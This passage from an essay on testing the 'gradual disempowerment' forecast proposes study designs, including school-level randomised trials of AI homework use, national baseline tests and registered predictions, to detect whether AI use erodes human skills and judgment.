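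The defenders' reply also limits the evidence they can use. If today's weak effects don't count against the forecast because the threshold is far away, the defenders can't cite today's flattering chatbots in its favor unless someone can explain how these chatbots bring the threshold closer.

Both sides could use a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. A four-week trial that finds no harm does not meet this standard as a test of safety over decades. Neither does a graph of rising AI use as a test of disempowerment, because use would rise whether or not people were losing influence. A forecast that nobody can test may still be true, but its supporters have little reason to be confident in it.

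*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could study a slow loss as it happened and respond then. This would work only if they noticed the loss in time and could still act. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend checking the second condition by assessing whether organisations could return to human decision-making. For example, a benefits office could switch off its AI system for one week a year and count how many cases its staff decided correctly. If the count fell every year, waiting to respond would look increasingly risky.

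### Study designs that could start now

**Randomising whole groups.** Felton suggests that trials that randomise whole groups could be valuable for studying widespread access to generative AI. One school could give every pupil a chatbot while a similar school gave pupils none. Researchers could also vary the share of pupils with access, as in the school trials suggested earlier for social media. Workplaces could run similar trials with teams. Ideally the participants would be new to AI, but a survey cited in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how young people learn* (2026) found that 66.5 per cent of 13- to 18-year-olds already used it to support their literacy and learning.

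The foundation is recruiting English schools for three randomised trials in spring and summer 2027.

| Research team | Subject | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Maths, Year 9 | Guided AI or usual homework support, for six weeks | In class | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Science, Year 10 | Revision with guided AI, standard AI or no AI | Without AI, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
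| University of Leeds and partners | Biology, Year 9 | Learning with or without AI | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The science trial is especially useful because it randomly assigns how pupils use AI, whereas Contractor and Reyes let students choose. But all three trials are too short to show whether habitually relying on AI weakens a skill.

Researchers could test some effects of AI in schools by studying staggered rollouts. Estonia planned to give ChatGPT accounts to 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 from September 2025, according to THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025). Eurydice, a European network that reports on education, says the programme expanded across general and vocational education in 2026/27. Researchers could compare the first students to get accounts with those who got them a year later. This would measure the effect of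 official accounts and teacher training rather than chatbot use in general, because students in both groups could already use free chatbots at home.

Estonia is also running a large randomised trial, led by the University of Tartu with Stanford and OpenAI. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that it combines students' chat logs with standardised tests and measures of persistence and motivation. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes measures, developed with the same universities, that follow students over time instead of relying on a final exam. But ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reports that the Estonian tools guide students through problems. Good results therefore wouldn't show that ordinary chatbots are harmless.

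When a chatbot goes down for a day, researchers could compare the work of people who normally rely on it with that of people who don't. A drop in quality would show dependence, but not necessarily a lost skill. An accountant without a spreadsheet also works more slowly, but may be no worse at accounting than before she had one. To detect a lost skill, researchers would need to know how well the same people did the work before they had AI.

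Researchers could give people of the same age the same unaided task every year, keeping the questions secret so nobody could practise. They could also archive samples of public writing, cut to equal lengths to avoid the error in the Reddit study. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Those figures would be more useful alongside a record of what people can still do or decide for themselves.

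Both sides could register predictions by publishing probabilities for the same event. Suppose believers in gradual disempowerment give a 70 per cent chance, and sceptics a 20 per cent chance, that by the end of 2030 officials who check an AI system's decisions will miss more than half of the errors that researchers plant. A reader who initially gives the believers a 20 per cent chance of being right should move to 47 per cent if this happens and 9 per cent if it doesn't. If both sides had given the event a 70 per cent chance, neither outcome should change her estimate.

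### A worked example: students' independent judgment

Suppose someone claims that three years of regular AI use at secondary school makes students at least 0.20 standard deviations worse at judging evidence on their own. A trial could test this claim as follows.

To measure the outcome, pupils would spend an hour once a year without devices, reading short articles on unfamiliar subjects. Some articles would contain a flaw, such as a correlation presented as a cause. Pupils would write down what they believe and why, and markers who don't know which school they attend would score the answers. In a second test, pupils would work with an AI assistant that gives some wrong answers, and researchers would count how many they catch. This needs a separate test because a pupil could do badly alone and still be good at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

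The trial starts with 11-year-olds, who have had less time than older pupils to get used to AI. It randomly assigns schools either to provide an ordinary chatbot for homework or to try to keep homework free of AI. Some pupils will ignore the rules. If 80 per cent of pupils in the first group and 30 per cent in the second become regular users, the difference is 50 percentage points, so a loss of 0.20 for each regular user appears as a gap of only 0.10 between the groups.

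**Size of the trial.** To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.10, researchers would need about 1,570 pupils in each group if the pupils were unrelated. But pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so that number has to be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of pupils tested at each school and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 50 pupils per school and *ρ* at 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,400 pupils from 108 schools. The two groups together would be more than three times the size of the largest English trial in the table.

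**Expected size and refuting result.** Supporters of the claim expect an effect of −0.20 or worse on regular users. Someone who extrapolates from Contractor and Reyes would expect a gain. With 216 schools, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.14 either side of the estimate. The researchers could publish these verdicts in advance:

| Estimated effect after three years | 95% interval | Verdict |
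|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.11 | AI use harms judgment |
| −0.10 | −0.24 to +0.04 | Undecided |
| 0.00 | −0.14 to +0.14 | The claimed loss of 0.20 is refuted |
| +0.20 | +0.06 to +0.34 | AI use improves judgment |

These estimates assume that only a pupil's own use affects her. If her classmates' use matters too, the researchers should rely on the unadjusted difference in outcomes between the two groups of schools.

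**Time horizon.** The verdict comes after three years, whatever the first-year results. If the claim fails, its supporters could still say that the harm takes ten years to appear, but they would have to register that as a new claim with its own date. The chatbots will change during the trial, so a second set of schools could start two years later. Comparing the first-year results of both sets would help show whether newer models had different effects.

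The trial would test for harm to pupils, but to measure a national decline, researchers would have to give the same test to successive random national samples of 14-year-olds. Suppose scores fell by 0.30 standard deviations, 60 per cent of pupils had become regular AI users, and the trial's estimated loss was 0.20 for each regular user. Pupils' own AI use would then account for 0.12 standard deviations, or 40 per cent of the fall, and wider spillovers or other causes would account for the rest.

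The national tests should begin before the trial. Orben told the online magazine Future that scientists should start collecting data years before the public begins to worry about a technology. It is too late for that with AI, but a baseline from 2027 would still come before today's 11-year-olds have spent their teens with it.
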